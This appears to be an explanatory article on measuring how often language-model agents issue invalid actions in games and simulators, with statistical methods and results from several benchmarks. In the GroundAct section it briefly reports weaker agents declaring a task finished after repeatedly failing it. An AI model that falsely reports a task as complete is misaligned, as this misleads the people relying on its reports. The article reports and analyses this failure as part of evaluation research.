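Replay tests each choice of action separately. Every agent faces the same recorded states, so none can score badly because an earlier mistake put it in a difficult state. But Replay cannot show how an agent copes with the consequences of its own actions, because the states come from the recorded player's actions. If an agent closes the fridge and forgets about it, later states still show the fridge as the recorded player left it.

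Rollout includes those consequences, so it is closer to how an agent would actually run. Its drawback is that each agent meets different states. The rate can fall when mistakes lead to confusing situations, or rise when the agent mostly stays in easy ones. For example, a simulated shopper that spends the session scrolling never has to name an item correctly. Five of the nine simulators had a higher rate in Rollout than in Replay.

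The difference between the two rates comes from the sampling method as well as the states. In Replay the model always chose the most probable next word, while in Rollout it sampled with some randomness, which can change the number of invalid actions. To measure the effect of the states alone, researchers would have to use the same sampling method in both settings. Mouseli and Moayedi likewise warn against comparing absolute rates from their saved histories with rates from free-running episodes.

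### How certain the rate is

A rate of 60% from 50 actions is much less certain than a rate of 60% from 5,000. For independent actions, a standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed rate and n the number of actions, the 95% limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 30 valid actions out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%. This method also works near 0% and 100%, where many valid-action rates lie. For 50 out of 50, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval of zero width at 100%, even though 50 valid actions don't prove that the agent never takes an invalid one.

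The Wilson interval treats every action in an agent's log as independent evidence, so it can be too narrow when an agent repeats a mistake. Suppose an agent plays ten episodes of 50 actions. In nine of them every action is valid, and in the tenth the agent repeats the same invalid command 50 times. The pooled rate is 90%, and with n = 500 the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 92%. But the 50 invalid actions are one mistake repeated. The rate would have been 80% if the agent had got stuck in two episodes and 100% if it had not got stuck at all, both well outside the interval.

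The clustered bootstrap addresses this by resampling whole episodes. A program draws ten episodes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the pooled rate for that draw. It does this at least a thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, which in this example is 70% to 100%. Even this range is a rough estimate with only ten episodes, but it reflects how little can be learned from the log about how often loops occur.

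Mouseli and Moayedi resample whole episodes for all their confidence intervals, because commands from the same episode are not independent. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a study of trust in agents over long tasks, does the same with 1,000 resamples, but it measures how well various signals perform rather than action validity.

Episodes can also be related to each other. Dupty and colleagues tested their agents on 128 episodes from 91 distinct games, so some games appeared more than once. An agent that misreads a game's kitchen in one episode may well misread it again when the game is repeated. *Consistency Is Not Correction* addresses a similar problem by merging tasks with duplicate configurations into one cluster before resampling, so that repeated content does not count as independent evidence.

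If no episode contains an invalid action, resampling fails because every resample gives the same rate and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Consistency Is Not Correction* reports an upper limit for a similar case, in which two policies never differ in their outcomes. The limit on the share of clusters in which they might differ is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the same formula applies to episodes without invalid actions. If none of 128 independent episodes contains an invalid action, the true share of episodes with one could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

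For the GameWorld models with no invalid actions, the upper limit depends on whether tasks or games are treated as independent. Treating the 170 tasks as independent gives a limit of 1.7% of tasks. But tasks in the same game share controls, so a model that understands them in one task will probably understand them in the others. Treating only the 34 games as independent gives a limit of 8.4% of games.

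Comparisons between two agents are more precise when both play the same episodes, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Mouseli and Moayedi start each numbered episode from the same initial state in every condition and compare the conditions pair by pair. Their test randomly reverses the signs of the per-episode differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. It reverses signs because either sign would be equally likely if the conditions were equivalent.

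None of these methods can measure variation that the experiment did not include. Dupty and colleagues trained each agent in their controlled comparison once, with the same random seed. Resampling an agent's episodes can show how much its rate might vary with a different selection of games, but not how much it would vary if they trained the agent again.

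## What invalid actions show about an agent's grasp of rules and state

Even a precise valid-action rate does not show why commands fail. Suppose the agent sends "take apple from fridge" while the fridge is closed. The game rejects the command because a player can only take food out of an open container. The agent may not know this rule, may know it but not apply it, or may apply it correctly while wrongly believing that the fridge is still open. (A belief here is the picture of the state that the agent's output implies.) The log looks the same in all three cases. A command can also fail because the agent chose a good action but wrote it in a form that the harness cannot read.

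| Cause | Example with the fridge closed | Change that should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not following the output format | Writes "open fridge" outside the required block | A simpler format or a more lenient parser |
| Not knowing a rule | Has no information that a closed container blocks access | Adding the rule to the prompt |
| Misapplying a known rule | Has the rule and the state in its prompt, and still tries to take the apple | Making the agent check each command against the rule |
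| A false belief about the state | Acts as if the fridge were open | Showing the current state on every turn |

The reason for refusing a command narrows down the possible causes of the error. An unreadable reply points to a formatting problem, and an attempt to take a sandwich that was never in the kitchen suggests a false belief. But a refusal identifies only the condition the command broke, not why the agent broke it. "The fridge is closed" is compatible with three of the four causes, and ALFWorld's single message, "Nothing happens", is compatible with even more.

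Controlled changes to the prompt give better evidence of why an agent chooses invalid actions. If the errors stop when the harness shows the current state, the agent probably had a false belief about that state. If they continue when both the rule and the state are in the prompt, the agent is probably misapplying the rule. The change has to be narrow, though. A list of legal moves, for instance, removes the need to know the rules and to track the state, so it can't show which of the two the agent was failing to do.

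### Refusals under fog of war

Ricci (2026) gives the most detailed count of why actions are refused, using *Age of LLM*, a strategy game in which two models try to destroy each other's bases on a grid of 13 by 7 cells. Fog of war hides every cell outside the range of a player's own units and buildings. A model can send up to three actions per turn. If one is illegal, the engine discards it, the model loses that action, and the engine reports the failure to the model on its next turn.

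In 54 matches between 15 models, the engine refused 295 of the 5,258 actions Ricci reports, an illegal-action rate of 5.6%.

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cell is outside the agent's field of view | 101 | 34.2% |
| The unit does not exist or is not the agent's own | 55 | 18.6% |
| The cell already has a building | 35 | 11.9% |
| The destination is out of range | 22 | 7.5% |
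| There is no valid enemy target at the cell | 14 | 4.7% |
| The type of action does not exist | 14 | 4.7% |
| A ground unit cannot move onto a building | 13 | 4.4% |
| Other reasons | 41 | 13.9% |

The total of 5,258 probably leaves out the refused actions. It equals the sum of six recognised types of action, so it excludes the 14 of unknown type. All 829 attacks in the total destroyed or damaged something, yet the engine refused at least 14 attacks for lack of a target. Adding the refusals to the denominator would make the rate 5.3%.

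The two largest groups make up 53% of the refusals, and attacks on cells without a valid target bring the share to 58%. Ricci classifies all of these as errors about fog or state, and concludes that the illegal-action rate measures belief tracking (keeping an accurate picture of a hidden and changing board) more than instruction following.

That conclusion depends partly on what the harness counted. When a reply could not be read as JSON, the required data format, the harness asked again and recorded the failure separately. If the 79 such replies counted as illegal actions, format errors and unknown action types would make up about a quarter of the total, and errors about fog or state would drop to about 45%. This comparison is rough because one reply can contain three actions. But excluding most format errors makes the rate seem to have little to do with following instructions.

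The largest group is also hard to interpret. The prompt includes the rule that a player can build only on a cell currently in view, and each turn the model receives the board as its side sees it. A model that orders a mine on an unseen cell may have broken the rule without being wrong about the cell. The prompt also states that actions take effect one by one. If a model moves a scout and then tries to build on a cell that only the scout could see, the engine rejects the building as out of view. The model's picture of the board was accurate when the turn began, but the model failed to work out the effect of its first action.

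The 55 references to missing units raise a similar problem. The models have no memory between turns apart from the record of diplomatic messages, and each turn they receive the exact identifiers of their units, so a reference to a dead tank is unlikely to be left over from an old list. Some of these errors may involve new units, which can move on the turn the player produces them. Their identifiers have not yet appeared in any observation, so the model would have to guess them. Attacks on cells that the enemy has left, of which there were at most 14, are easier to read as signs of a stale belief, as are actions aimed at eliminated players in Secret Mafia.

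Some errors may be misclassified in the other direction. If a tank runs into an enemy hidden by the fog, the engine reports an occupied destination, an error that Ricci groups with rule errors.

If the models made far fewer illegal moves in a version of the game without fog, poor belief tracking would be the natural explanation for the difference. A breakdown of refusal reasons by model would also help. Ricci describes Grok 4.3, which had the highest illegal-action rate (8.6%), as a poor tracker of the fog, and Gemini Pro 3.1, which had the lowest (1.1%), as a good one. But Ricci gives the reasons for refusal only as totals for all 15 models, so Grok 4.3's additional errors could be mostly about range or terrain.

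### Chinese chess with and without the board

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* varies what the agent can see. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. Twelve models each played every position three times in each of two settings, for 357 trials per model per setting. In the sighted setting, every message contains the current board and a list of legal moves. In the restricted setting, the model sees the board once and afterwards learns only what moved, what was captured, what material remains and whether there is a check.

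These are the percentages of trials that each model lost through invalid or missing commands:

| Model | Restricted | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2% | 2.2% |
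| GPT-OSS 120B | 31.9% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.8% | 0.8% |

The appendix casts doubt on whether the ability to remember a board separates Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral Large 3 lost 310 of its 357 restricted trials before playing a single move, and MiniMax M2.5 lost 313. The models had nothing to remember at that stage because the board was still in the first message.

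The two settings use different prompts, and the trouble was in the restricted one, which is a general prompt for blindfold play. It lists where the pieces stand at the start of a normal game and includes a statement that the player cannot see the board at any point. The first message then shows the actual endgame. Across all models, 70.5% of the rejected moves on the first turn (2,330 of 3,304) would have been legal only from the normal starting position, compared with 2.6% in the sighted setting.

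These models acted on a false belief about the state, but the harness had supplied it. The models that did well used the board in the first message and ignored the instructions that contradicted it. They also recovered better from rejected moves. In the restricted setting, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro found a legal move within three further attempts at least 88% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5. The models therefore differ greatly in how they handle conflicting information, which is useful to know but is a different ability from remembering a board.

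The table also combines two kinds of failure. Of the 117 sighted trials in it, 105 ended because the model gave no command and 12 because it reached the limit on invalid ones. In the restricted setting, 1,178 ended at the limit and 6 without a command. Qwen 3.7 Max's 25.5% corresponds to 91 sighted trials, so at least 79 of them ended with a missing command. Its rate improved to 3.4% in the restricted setting because it mostly stopped omitting commands, which does not show that it understood the game better without the board.

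In a separate fault, the harness tested the wrong side for check, so the field for whether a player was in check read "No" in all 57,000 messages and simulation results where it appeared. Any move that leaves the player in check is illegal. A sighted agent could still consult the list of legal moves, but a restricted agent had only the moves and this field to go on, so trusting the field could lead it to make an illegal move. The error cannot explain the forfeits on the first turn, because the opening message has no check field. For later turns, the researchers corrected the recorded results but could not determine how the models would have played with accurate information.

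They also ran a smaller experiment with a corrected check field and the same basic prompt throughout. It varied whether each message included the board and legal moves, and whether the agent could use commands to view the board, list legal moves or test a line of play. The table shows the share of attempted moves that the harness rejected.

| What the agent had | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
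| Board and legal moves in every message, plus commands | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Board and legal moves in every message, no commands | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Commands only | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 6.9% | 3.6% |

With the prompt held constant, removing both the board and the list of legal moves raised the rejection rate by about five points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and three for GPT-5.5. This is better evidence of how tracking a position from memory affects the rejection rate, though it comes from about 20 positions per model, all of which the model had already won at least once. Nobody ran the experiment on Mistral Large 3 or MiniMax M2.5, so it is unknown how much of their collapse came from the prompt. Because the board and the list were removed together, the increase may come from misapplied rules as well as false beliefs about the position. Showing the board without the list would separate the two.

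In the sighted trials, agents could test a sequence of up to eight moves on a copy of the board, supplying the moves for both sides. Sequences of one move were legal 96.3% of the time, but only 47.6% of sequences of three or four moves were legal throughout. If every move had an independent 96.3% chance of being legal, about 86% of four-move sequences would be. The models seem to make more errors when they have to work out a position that the harness has not shown them. However, some of the difference comes from which models tested longer sequences. GPT-5.5, which rarely made illegal moves, mostly tested single moves, while Mistral Large 3 tried some of the longest sequences and seldom completed one.

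### Errors around a single rule

Ludo has no hidden information. In *LUDOBENCH*, the prompt gives the positions of all the pieces, the dice roll and the rules, but no list of legal moves. A piece must land exactly on the finish square, so a piece two squares away cannot move on a roll of four.

The rates for each category imply that Qwen-Plus made about 18 illegal moves in 440 positions, 17 of them in the 40 positions designed to test overshooting. It made none in nine of the other ten categories. The overshooting category counts any illegal move, but Qwen-Plus made so few elsewhere that most of the 17 were probably attempts to overshoot.

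The prompt contained both the rule and the positions, so an unknown rule or a hidden state can't easily explain this. That leaves misapplication, in which the model may have ignored the rule or added the roll to the piece's position incorrectly. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude-3.5-Haiku made no illegal moves in the same 40 positions, so the wording was clear enough for some models of the time. Researchers could ask Qwen-Plus where the piece would land before asking it to choose. If it gave the right square and still chose that piece, arithmetic would not be the problem.

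Qwen-2.5-7B made no illegal moves in the three categories where the roll was always a six, but made them in at least half of the positions in seven others. *LUDOBENCH* attributes this to simpler decisions being easier for weaker models. Another possible explanation is that a six makes more answers legal. Suppose a player has two pieces on the board and two still at base. A piece can leave base only on a six, so after a five at most two of the four possible answers are legal, whereas after a six all four may be. A model that picked pieces at random would make many errors after a five and few after a six, so the absence of errors after a six would not be evidence that a model understood the rule about sixes.

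Error rates in different situations depend partly on how many of the possible actions are legal. When most are legal, an agent needs little knowledge of the rules or state to achieve a low error rate. Reporting how often a random player would act legally in each situation would give readers a baseline for comparison.

### Conditions that the instruction leaves out

In the tests so far, the relevant constraints were rules of a game. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can work out constraints from the properties of objects. Its simulator describes rooms in text, including each object's weight and what each tool can do. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50 kg spool of cable and a coffee stain. The agent can lift the mug, but the other two items have requirements that the instruction doesn't mention. The spool exceeds the agent's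 load limit, so it needs a partner, and it must pick up a cloth before it can wipe away the stain.

The set of available actions changes as the agent works. Picking up the cloth adds "clean", and putting it down removes that action again. Wang and colleagues describe weaker models that try to lift the spool alone, repeat the attempt after an explicit error message, and then declare the task finished. Not knowing the rule might explain the first attempt, but it is a poor explanation for the repetition, because the agent had already been told what went wrong.

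The headline finding is that success falls from 85–96% when the instruction fully specifies the action to 29–53% when feasibility depends on facts it does not mention. The lower range fits only the hardest category, in which agents have to combine several skills, such as finding tools and working together. The drop is usually smaller when a task turns on one unstated fact. These are the success rates of four of the 15 models:

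| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| Needs a tool the instruction does not name | 89.9% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 56.4% |
| Needs a partner the instruction does not mention | 91.0% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 65.4% |
| Needs a comparison, such as finding the heaviest box | 55.7% | 77.8% | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| Combines several of these, with a partner | 53.0% | 32.0% | 48.5% | 28.6% |

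Claude Opus 4.6 loses only four or five points when it has to infer that it needs a tool or a partner. Its much larger drop in the combined tasks could come from their complexity as well as the missing information.

These are success rates, and they do not translate directly into rates of invalid actions. An agent that tries to lift the spool alone will have its command rejected, but one that moves the second-heaviest box when asked to move the heaviest has issued a valid command. DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the comparison tasks, and errors of that kind could leave its valid-action rate unchanged.

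Wang and colleagues also showed some models the complete state, so they no longer had to explore. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate in the tool tasks rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, which suggests that much of its difficulty had been finding the tools. But its success rate in the tasks with an unmentioned partner fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The researchers suggest that the extra detail made it harder to pick out the few facts that mattered, such as an object's weight. This complicates the use of full information as a test for false beliefs, because an agent that still makes errors may be misapplying a rule or failing to find the relevant fact in a much longer prompt.

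Training can also improve one kind of grasp far more than another. After Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on examples of successful play, its success on direct commands rose from 0.6% to 76.3%. On tasks that needed a partner the instructions didn't mention, its success rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%. The model had learned to produce working commands but still rarely identified when a task needed more than one agent.

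### Legal steps and an incoherent map

False beliefs do not always lead to invalid actions. In one XiangqiBench trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved a piece and wrongly stated that the move gave check. Black replied with checkmate. The move was legal, so it would count as a success in a valid-action rate.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be right about which steps are legal nearly all the time and still have recovered almost none of the rules of its world. The paper studies worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, including many board games. It proves that a model has recovered all the rules of such a world if it identifies exactly the right set of legal next steps in every state.

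In a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full, the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Suppose a program picks one of the seven columns at random without looking at the board. If the board has 1,000 rows, the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. With the usual six rows, it would be legal about 86% of the time if all combinations of column heights were equally common.

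To detect this kind of ignorance, Vafa and colleagues look at longer continuations. For example, two six-row boards can be identical except that the first column holds two discs on one board and three on the other. Every column is a legal next move on both boards, so testing only the next move cannot show whether a model knows the difference. But the first column has room for four more discs on one board and only three on the other, so dropping four discs there in a row is legal only on the first board.

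The distinction test collects these distinguishing continuations, each cut off at the first step that is legal on one board and illegal on the other. It compares the true set with the set implied by the model, which accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, such as 1%. The test has two scores:

recall = true distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing ÷ all true distinguishing continuations

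precision = the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct ÷ all of the model's distinguishing continuations

The random program accepts every continuation on every board. It finds no differences between any two boards, so its recall is zero.

The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state. For example, playing column one and then column two gives the same column heights as playing them in the reverse order, and both orders leave room for five more discs in column one. If a model accepts five after one history but only four after the other, it is treating one position as two. Because the same continuations are valid after both histories, the pair scores one if the model accepts the same continuations after each and zero otherwise.

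Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each model received a starting point and a destination and predicted the route one turn at a time. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and one from random walks through the streets.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
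|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three models' rounded percentages of legal turns look identical, though no model was perfect. But only the model trained on random walks could reliably tell different states apart, and even that model failed to recognise about half of the cases in which two routes led to the same state.

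The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by that model's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over the streets between them. To check whether random mistakes could produce such a map, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the number of errors alone does not explain the incoherence.

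The researchers tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one and letting it continue. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. A game harness that plays a random fallback action does much the same to an agent, moving it to a state that its own choice would not have led to.

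Language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true, and its compression precision was only 0.21. Its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression precision among the eight models tested was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives a maximum of 40%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

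The taxi models had a harder task than many game agents because they had to infer their location from the turns taken so far. An agent that sees the whole board before each move can choose legal moves without remembering earlier ones. The tests matter most for agents that depend on the record of earlier steps, as in ALFWorld. Researchers could give such an agent two different histories that leave the kitchen in the same state, and ask which sequences of commands would work next. If it answered that it could open the fridge and take the apple after one history but not the other, it would fail the compression test, even if every command it had sent was valid.

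## Why the rate is reported beside the task score

Suppose two agents each have 50 steps to put an apple on the kitchen table, and both run out. The first searches the drawers, sink and countertop with commands that all work. The second tries 50 times to take the apple out of a closed fridge. Both score zero, but their valid-action rates are 100% and 0%. The first agent needs a better idea of where to look, while the second needs to notice that the fridge is closed.

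In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for agents in general, pointing out that an average success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a catastrophic action such as deleting files.

The valid-action rate can also help compare agents on tasks so hard that almost every agent fails. If one agent solves one of 100 tasks and another solves three, the difference could easily be luck. But at 50 steps per task, each agent has issued about 5,000 commands. A gap between 70% and 90% valid would be hard to put down to chance, even allowing for errors that cluster within episodes.

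Reporting the valid-action rate beside the task score helps more when the environment gives no partial credit. ALFWorld gives none, so all failed runs get the same score. Jericho's text adventures award points for milestones. Cui and colleagues used 54 of them to compare five strong models that reason at length before acting ("thinking" models) with five that do not. The thinking models completed 3.6% of their runs and the others 0.4%. Parser errors followed 6.9% of the thinking models' actions and 9.7% of the others', a small difference. The gap in game points was clearer, with averages of 16.2 out of 100 for the thinking models and 10.0 for the others.

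### Four combinations of validity and score

Published results include all four combinations of high or low valid-action rate and high or low task score. "High" and "low" are relative here, since neither measure has a standard threshold. The StarCraft II figures below come from *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the ALFWorld figures come from Wen and colleagues.

| Validity | Score | Case | Valid actions | Task score |
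|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | DeepSeek-V3 in StarCraft II | 88.5% | 72.9% of games won |
| High | Low | Thinking models in Jericho | 93.1% (no parser error) | 3.6% of runs completed |
| Low | High | GPT-4o in ALFWorld, with a memory of successful plans | 73.7% | 85.8% of tasks completed |
| Low | Low | Qwen2.5-7B in StarCraft II, without planning or checking modules | 20.8% | 1.7% of games won |

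An agent with a high valid-action rate and a low score can operate the game but makes little progress in it. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a non-thinking model, scored 40 points in the first 71 steps of Zork I, then spent its last 30 actions returning to places it had already visited and retrying actions that had brought no progress. A more lenient parser would barely help such an agent. The step limit also holds scores down, because even a walkthrough earns only 58.2 points on average in 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model Cui and colleagues tested on these games, scored 24.9 after 100 steps and 66.9 after 500. A walkthrough reaches 95.8 in 500 steps, so most of the remaining gap comes from how the model plays.

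An agent can combine a low valid-action rate with a high task score only where invalid actions carry little penalty. If a task needs at least m valid actions and the agent has a budget of T steps, an agent that succeeds must have a valid-action rate of at least m ÷ T in that episode. In the test suite of Cui and colleagues, T is 100. A walkthrough of their ALFWorld games takes 5.83 steps on average, so an agent could succeed with a rate of about 6%. The average Jericho walkthrough takes 87.15 steps, which would require a rate of about 87%, although individual games differ a great deal (some Jericho games take 17 steps and others more than 500). Where a single invalid action forfeits the game, an agent cannot have a low valid-action rate and a high score.

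A low valid-action rate with a low task score is the hardest combination to interpret, because the agent may have had a good plan that its invalid commands ruined, or no plan worth carrying out. To find out which, someone has to change one part of the agent and run it again, as Shen and colleagues did in StarCraft II.

### Valid orders and wins in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy their opponent. The SC2Arena benchmark lets language models play it through text. The model receives a summary of the visible game and replies with JSON orders that name the units involved and, where necessary, a target. An order can fail because the JSON is malformed, the player lacks the resources for the building, or the unit does not exist.

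In their appendix, Shen and colleagues give the usual formula for the valid action ratio, valid decisions divided by all decisions attempted. They count a decision as valid if it is well formed and the game can execute it. They class the ratio as an efficiency measure, along with the number of tokens (units of text) the model uses per decision, and list the win rate separately as a performance measure.

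The tested agent, StarEvolve, has a planner that writes commands in plain language and an executor that turns them into JSON. Both have verifiers that return faulty work with an explanation so the agent can correct it. Each model played 60 games against the game's level-6 built-in opponent, 20 with each of the three races.

| Model | Games won | Valid actions | Average length of won games | Tokens per decision |
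|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% ± 10.0 | 47.8% ± 4.0 | 812 seconds | 2,340 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.0% ± 8.5 | 73.0% ± 3.6 | 477 seconds | 1,296 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9% ± 6.2 | 88.5% ± 3.4 | 382 seconds | 1,437 |

Qwen2.5-7B won more games than Qwen3-8B, although more than half of its decisions were invalid. The large difference in validity appeared again against the level-7 opponent, where the ratios were 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 70.1% for Qwen3-8B. The difference in wins, 33 against 27, is much less certain. The paper's table does not explain its ± ranges, but the 95% Wilson intervals are 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and 33% to 58% for Qwen3-8B. If the two models were equally strong, a gap of six wins or more would still appear in roughly three out of ten such comparisons.

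These results show that an advantage of 25 points in validity need not bring a clear advantage in wins. They do not show that the model with more invalid actions was the better player. They also cannot show how much the invalid orders hurt either model's play, because the two models differ in their training and presumably in their strategy. The ratio also gives every order the same weight, whether it trains one more worker or launches the decisive attack.

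Qwen2.5-7B's wins took 70% longer than Qwen3-8B's. Failed orders may have delayed it without preventing the wins, but a slower strategy could produce the same result. It also used far more text. If both measures count the same decisions, Qwen2.5-7B used about 4,900 tokens per valid decision and Qwen3-8B about 1,800. That difference would matter to someone paying for the model even if the win rates were identical.

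All three models had verifiers, so the ratios describe each model together with its verifiers. The formula does not specify whether a draft that a verifier sends back counts as an attempted decision. To measure what the modules contribute, Shen and colleagues removed them from the Qwen2.5-7B agent and played 60 games with each version against the level-7 opponent.

| Verifiers | Planner | Games won | Valid actions |
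|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Yes | No | 40.0% | 50.6% |
| No | Yes | 36.7% | 18.6% |
| No | No | 1.7% | 20.8% |

This comparison is better evidence about cause because the model stays the same. Without verifiers, adding the planner raised wins from 1 to 22 while the share of valid actions hardly changed, so validity alone did not determine the score. Because about four in five decisions failed in both versions, the planner must have improved what the agent did with its valid actions, or which decisions were valid.

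It did seem to matter, however. Adding verifiers raised validity by about 30 points whether or not there was a planner, and wins rose from 22 to 33 with one and from 1 to 24 without. The gain with the planner is hard to attribute to validity, because the planner's verifier also checks commands against strategic advice, such as not putting up redundant buildings. An agent without a planner presumably has no plans to check, which leaves the executor's verifier. That verifier tests only syntax, parameters and resources, so the rise from 1 win to 24 comes closer to showing what executable orders are worth. (Fine-tuning the same small model later raised both numbers together.)

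### Executable commands and progress in ALFWorld

Wen and colleagues designed their agent around the same distinction. They argue that an agent can fail locally, by issuing a command the environment rejects, or globally, by drifting from its goal, and that these failures need different remedies.

Each of the agent's two memories targets one kind of failure. The progress memory stores successful runs as sequences of stages, such as finding an egg, carrying it to the microwave and putting it in. The feasibility memory holds short programs that the system derives from refused commands. Before the agent sends a command, these programs check it against what the agent has seen. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message and a suggested correction, and can revise the command up to five times.

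GPT-4o played 134 ALFWorld tasks with each combination of memories.

| Memories | Tasks completed | Invalid actions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.9% | 16.7% | 22.6 |
| Progress only | 85.8% | 26.3% | 20.5 |
| Feasibility only | 90.3% | 13.0% | 20.3 |
| Both | 94.8% | 11.8% | 14.6 |

With the progress memory alone, the agent completed 12 more tasks than with neither, but its invalid-action rate rose by almost ten points, and refused commands rose from about 3.8 to about 5.4 per task. This may be because having a plan leads an agent to move on to the next stage before its conditions are met. Researchers need both rates to see that the memory helps the agent complete tasks but also increases its invalid actions.

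Because the model and the tasks are the same in every row, the experiment can show that each memory changed these numbers, but not how much of the extra success came from avoiding refusals. The feasibility memory blocks commands but also suggests corrections, and a good suggestion may move the task forward. Part of its effect on the rate also comes from how the rate is counted, since a command that the agent revises before sending never reaches ALFWorld and so can't count as invalid.

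A smaller test on 50 tasks compared ways of enforcing the rules, with the progress memory always present. When only checking programs enforced the rules, the agent succeeded on 94% of tasks and had an invalid-action rate of 11.0%. Also putting the rules in the prompt reduced that rate to 4.7%, with 92% success. The success rates differ by only one task, so the prompt rules may have done no harm, but more than halving the invalid-action rate did not visibly improve success.

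In an earlier ALFWorld study, the valid-action rate and the task score improved together. In 2024 Dongre and colleagues compared ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with their own ReSpAct, which can also talk to a user. Using GPT-4o on 134 games, they reported invalid-action rates of 13% for ReAct and 3% for ReSpAct, with average success rates of 79.4% and 85.3%. ReAct often made between 20 and 40 invalid actions in a game, while ReSpAct usually made no more than five.

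Dongre and colleagues used the loose definition, which counts an action as invalid if it doesn't use the available context, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Wen and colleagues. They also counted thoughts and speech as actions, which lowers the percentage of invalid actions for ReSpAct because it produced more thoughts and also spoke. But the extra outputs alone can't explain the drop from 13% to 3%, because the agent would have to produce more than four times as many outputs with the same number of errors, and the number of invalid actions per game also fell.

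The more serious problem is that the simulated user had a correct plan for the task. ReSpAct could ask where the tomato was and get a true answer, whereas ReAct had to search. When Dongre and colleagues told ReAct where the relevant objects were likely to be, its average success rose to 83.6%. This closed about 70% of the gap between the two agents, leaving a difference of roughly two games in 134. When the simulated user gave random information, ReSpAct's success fell to 32.1%, far below ReAct's.

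The results support the claim that an agent with a well-informed helper makes fewer invalid actions and completes more tasks. They don't show that speaking itself improves validity, or that the drop in invalid actions caused the additional successes, because knowing where the tomato is would help the agent both avoid invalid actions and finish the task. Comparing the invalid-action rates of ReSpAct and the better-informed ReAct would be a fairer test of whether conversation itself reduces invalid actions.

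### Which part of reliability the rate measures

Ouyang and colleagues call invalid-action statistics a "lightweight reliability signal", but that phrase does not specify what "reliability" means. Rabanser and colleagues take their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several properties. They divide it into four parts and propose twelve metrics. Valid-action rate is not one of the twelve, but it is more relevant to some of the four parts than to others.

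| Part of reliability | Question | What a valid-action rate can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | A comparison of rates between runs |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when wording, formats or tools change? | A comparison of rates before and after the change |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its success? | Nothing, unless the agent also states its confidence in each command |
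| Safety | How often does the agent break constraints, and how much harm follows? | A count of the violations that the environment refuses |

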